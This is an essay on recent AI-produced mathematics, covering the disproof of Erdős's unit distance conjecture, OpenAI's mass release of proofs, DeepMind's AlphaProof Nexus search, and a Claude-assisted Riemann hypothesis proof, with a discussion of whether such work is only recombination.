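In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if there are $n$ points in a plane. As OpenAI (2026) explains, points in a line give $n-1$ pairs and a simple square grid gives about $2n$. A finer grid does better. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/5. Each point has four neighbours one unit away along the axes, and because 3² + 4² = 5², it has eight more on the diagonals. By choosing the spacing well, Erdős obtained about

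$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, for some constant $C$. The exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement. The OpenAI model proved the opposite. For infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

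ScienceAlert reports that Sawin's version starts to beat the grid only at around $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ points. Nobody could have found this improvement by testing arrangements on a computer, so any search must have been through ideas for a construction.

### Old tools in a new arrangement

Mathematicians can write a grid point as $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into the factors $2 + i$ and $2 - i$. Dividing the first by the second gives $(3 + 4i)/5$, which is one unit from zero. Each additional prime that splits gives another choice of factors, and so more steps of length one. Erdős's construction stays in this system and uses more and more primes.

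The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems called number fields. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only one prime. In a field of degree $2f$, that prime can split into $f$ pairs of factors. If there are $k+1$ choices for each pair, there are $(k+1)^f$ combinations. These fall into $h$ classes, so some class contains at least $(k+1)^f/h$ of them, and comparing the members of that class gives at least that many steps of length one.

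The field also supplies a grid in $2f$ dimensions, which the construction projects onto the plane. The result is a set of at most $A^f$ points with at least $B^f/2$ pairs one unit apart, where $A$ and $B$ are constants and $B$ is larger. Ignoring the factor of 2,

$$\frac{\log(\text{pairs})}{\log(\text{points})} \geq \frac{f \log B}{f \log A} = \frac{\log B}{\log A} > 1.$$

As $f$ grows, the number of points grows without limit, but the exponent doesn't sink to 1.

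For this to work, the degree must grow without the grid becoming too sparse, and the chosen prime must keep splitting. Golod and Shafarevich's work from the 1960s provides infinite towers of such fields. The counting argument resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh used for a different purpose, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built towers in which infinitely many primes split. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of the proof that assumes only two earlier results without proving them, both about these towers. The other 14,831 lines of Lean code prove the main theorem and its supporting argument.

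The new idea was to let the degree of the field go to infinity. Sawin explains why number theorists could have considered a similar construction and missed this. The natural generalisation is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its points, but the main part of the count then matches Erdős's result for every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. A search that relied on small improvements would therefore have found none, much as a learner gets no signal from knowing only 19 of the 20 bits in a sparse parity.

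### Attempts made and dropped

OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from it noting that the best arrangements can always be algebraic but may have enormous degree. The passage then raises the possibility that this degree could itself produce counterexamples, and adds, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the proof, describes a trace in which the model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. Once it reached the crucial idea, in a passage that begins "Suppose optimistically that", it worked towards the proof quite methodically. This looks like search followed by something close to recombination, because the model proposed and dropped candidate approaches, then mostly put known results together.

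The model also spent most of the trace looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Shankar attributes this to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. One successful trace isn't enough to tell these apart, because a model that always looked for counterexamples would seem to have excellent judgment whenever one existed.

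The proof also contained unnecessary complications. The model used a more complicated kind of tower than it needed, apparently because it had noted possible "nuisances" with the simpler kind in one line of its reasoning. It also balanced the effects of many primes, where Sawin later needed only one. A solver that stops at the first approach that works would leave such complications in place.

According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and had no external program to search through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues say that it generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So the search seems to have happened inside the reasoning trace. OpenAI later measured the success rate with different amounts of computation, and Understanding AI notes that the model solved the problem only about half the time even with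 the most computation.

The older GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture when Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher, gave it a small hint. That resembles the experiment in which a base model wrote most of a correct solution with a few tokens from a trained one. GPT-5.5 could evidently carry out the construction but lacked a good enough way of choosing the direction.

### How mathematicians judged its originality

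Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert can do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all the possibilities, so the cost is roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

where $t$ is the time needed to complete the proof once the hint is known. A 10-bit hint replaces a search through 1,024 possibilities, and a 40-bit hint replaces one through about a trillion. Gowers adds that surprising hints should count for more than their length.

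For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would point towards generalising Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the complete list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances, which introduced several surprising ideas. He calls this speculation, but the number of hints is a useful measure because it describes recombination and search together. With the hints, someone only has to combine known steps instead of searching for them.

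Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, says a human would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the required towers exist. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who examined the proof could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them.

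Jacob Tsimerman had tried the problem himself, considering fields whose degree stays bounded. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found the idea intimidating because it involved so many choices and such attempts often fail. He also warns against calling a finished proof obvious in hindsight.

Shankar considers the result evidence that models can have original ideas and carry them out. Understanding AI concludes that the model pioneered no genuinely new techniques. Both can be right, since Shankar is judging the choice of approach and Understanding AI is judging the techniques used. The model solved the problem by abandoning the standard approach for an unusual one, which *OMEGA*'s "new strategy" questions also require, at a far lower level.

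Later use can also show a technique's value. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted this one within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Its reach seems limited, though, because Sawin found serious obstacles to using it on distinct distances or on unit distances in three dimensions.

### The October release

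In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, which suggests that the unit distance result was not just a lucky match between one problem and one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the problems were fully solved, another 27% were solved in special cases, and 42% had complete Lean certificates. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so the models no longer succeeded mainly by finding constructions that experts had dismissed.

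The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers shows composition at the level of whole theorems. The problem is whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had been unable to extend this result to fractions because they couldn't define the whole numbers among the fractions with a suitable formula. The model's proof doesn't need that definition and instead builds on two other new AI-written results from the same release.

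The most striking result in the release concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. The October proof rules out zeros in the strip with a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. These two regions make up a quarter of the strip.

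The 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes by filtering out others, and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict on its originality, "nothing much". They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

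These judgments can be reconciled. If the two methods were already available, the ingredients weren't new. But the methods did not fit together, and combining them required a new sieve. "Recombination" is therefore an incomplete description, because it omits the step that had stopped everyone else.

The proof also rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that Andrew Granville and others spent decades trying to exclude. A separate paper in the release proves this directly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians soon produced much simpler versions. Ben Green obtained one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and said that "no human originality is claimed". The undergraduate Kevin Barreto, also using AI, reduced the argument to three pages with more elementary classical tools. A short proof can be very hard to find, and the length of the original is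 little indication of how many new ideas it needed.

### A program that runs the search

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus is a clear example of external search. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues report in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that it resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Two of the Erdős problems had been open for 56 years, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

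In the basic version, a language model writes a proof in Lean and the Lean compiler checks it. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the full version, which keeps a population of proof sketches that compile but can contain gaps. Copies of the model pick a sketch and revise it, and they can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, a specialised system that searches a tree of possible proof steps. A shared cache lets other copies reuse AlphaProof's verdicts. The process ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes validation.

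This has all the parts of a search. The sketches are states, the revisions are moves, the compiler checks them, and the program can return to an earlier sketch. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* points out that, unlike the model in the unit distance case, the language model doesn't have to handle the entire argument on its own. Checking each step also prevents small errors from accumulating over a long proof.

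The basic agent solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones, so the more elaborate search mainly saved money on these problems. The comparison included only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it can't show how the basic agent would have done on the other 344. A different prover, described in *h1* (2026), also solved five of six problems chosen from the same work.

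Even when a program manages the attempts, the model guides the search. The compiler only identifies steps that fail, while the model writes every revision using what it has learned about which steps tend to work. Without that learning, there would be far too many possible Lean proofs to explore for a few hundred dollars.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps with several proof-checkers the next day.

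Alpöge's four-page note gives some idea of what the proof reused. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

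On this account, the plan came from an old proof, and the main novelty was a substitute for the step that didn't carry over. In March, Terence Tao had said a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like a new connection, but Alpöge admits to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read all the code, and expects it to contain unknown links between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques. It's too early to judge the proof's originality. The proof is also weaker evidence than the unit distance proof about what a model does alone, because Alpöge steered the work for months.

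### Whether "only recombination" is a meaningful verdict

Every Lean proof applies a small set of logical rules repeatedly, so at that level all of mathematics is recombination. Calling a proof recombination is informative only if we specify how large the known pieces are and what would count as going beyond them.

If the pieces are published theorems and techniques, much of the unit distance proof is recombination, and so is a lot of admired human work. Hendrik Lenstra used the same kind of infinite towers to build error-correcting codes, and Akshay Venkatesh used infinite sequences of number fields to pack spheres. Wood sees the AI result as a reminder that applying ideas from one field to another often leads to something powerful. Guth and Katz's work is different because it brought new tools into combinatorial geometry that then helped solve many other problems. If critics mean that AI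 has not done this, mathematicians can test their claim by watching whether AI-made tools spread to other problems.

The phrase also confuses the finished proof with the process of finding it. A published proof rarely contains dead ends, whoever wrote it. In the unit distance trace, the model dropped many ideas before the one that worked, so pure recombination doesn't describe the process. Blind search doesn't describe it either, because there are far too many ways to combine mathematical results for a model to succeed half of the time without strong preferences about what to try. Known tools, search and learned preferences all seem to have contributed.

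Gowers suspected that AI differed from human mathematicians only in degree, if at all. People might still find proofs that need longer hints, or search more efficiently. He saw no obvious sign in the model's chain of thought that it searched less efficiently than people do, and he expected AI to soon solve problems that would be harder to explain away.

### Missing traces and missing failures

The public record usually doesn't show how many wrong branches a model tried before the right one. OpenAI abridged the unit distance trace, and only ten of the October proofs come with the prompts and a compressed summary of the attempts. A summary can leave out repeated failures, or make an idea that emerged gradually look like a sudden insight. Even a complete trace might omit some of the search. Gowers says a lot more thought may lie behind each written step, which fits the evidence that newer models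 can do several steps of reasoning in one forward pass.

The solved problems are also a small and unrepresentative selection:

| Problems | Posed | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Integer-sequence conjectures, AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, including partial solutions | About 9% |

Counting only full solutions lowers the last figure to about 6%. These shares can't be used to rank the systems, because the problem sets differ too much in difficulty. But they do show that a description of successful reasoning leaves out more than nine problems in ten. On those problems, the models may have repeated themselves, missed whole branches of the search or lacked a necessary idea, and each of these failures would suggest a different limit. Wood makes a related point about the many convincing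 but wrong proofs AI has produced. OpenAI had to withdraw three of the October proofs within days and repair 14 others.

The number of attempts behind a success is often unclear. Leech and colleagues report that each October result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens. They conclude from this that the results didn't come from the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. The zero-free strip, though, didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computation. Pagel describes systems in which some agents supervise others, compare their progress and abandon dead ends. In such a system, a clean final trace could come from one agent that received the right direction after many others had failed.

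The proofs also don't show exactly what a model remembered. Victor Wang thinks the unit distance trace probably indicates that the model used Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work, but Wood notes that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier ideas. If a human author hadn't cited them, Wood would assume the author had worked them out independently. A language model may have learned from all of that literature, so a missing citation doesn't show whether it recalled an idea or rediscovered it.
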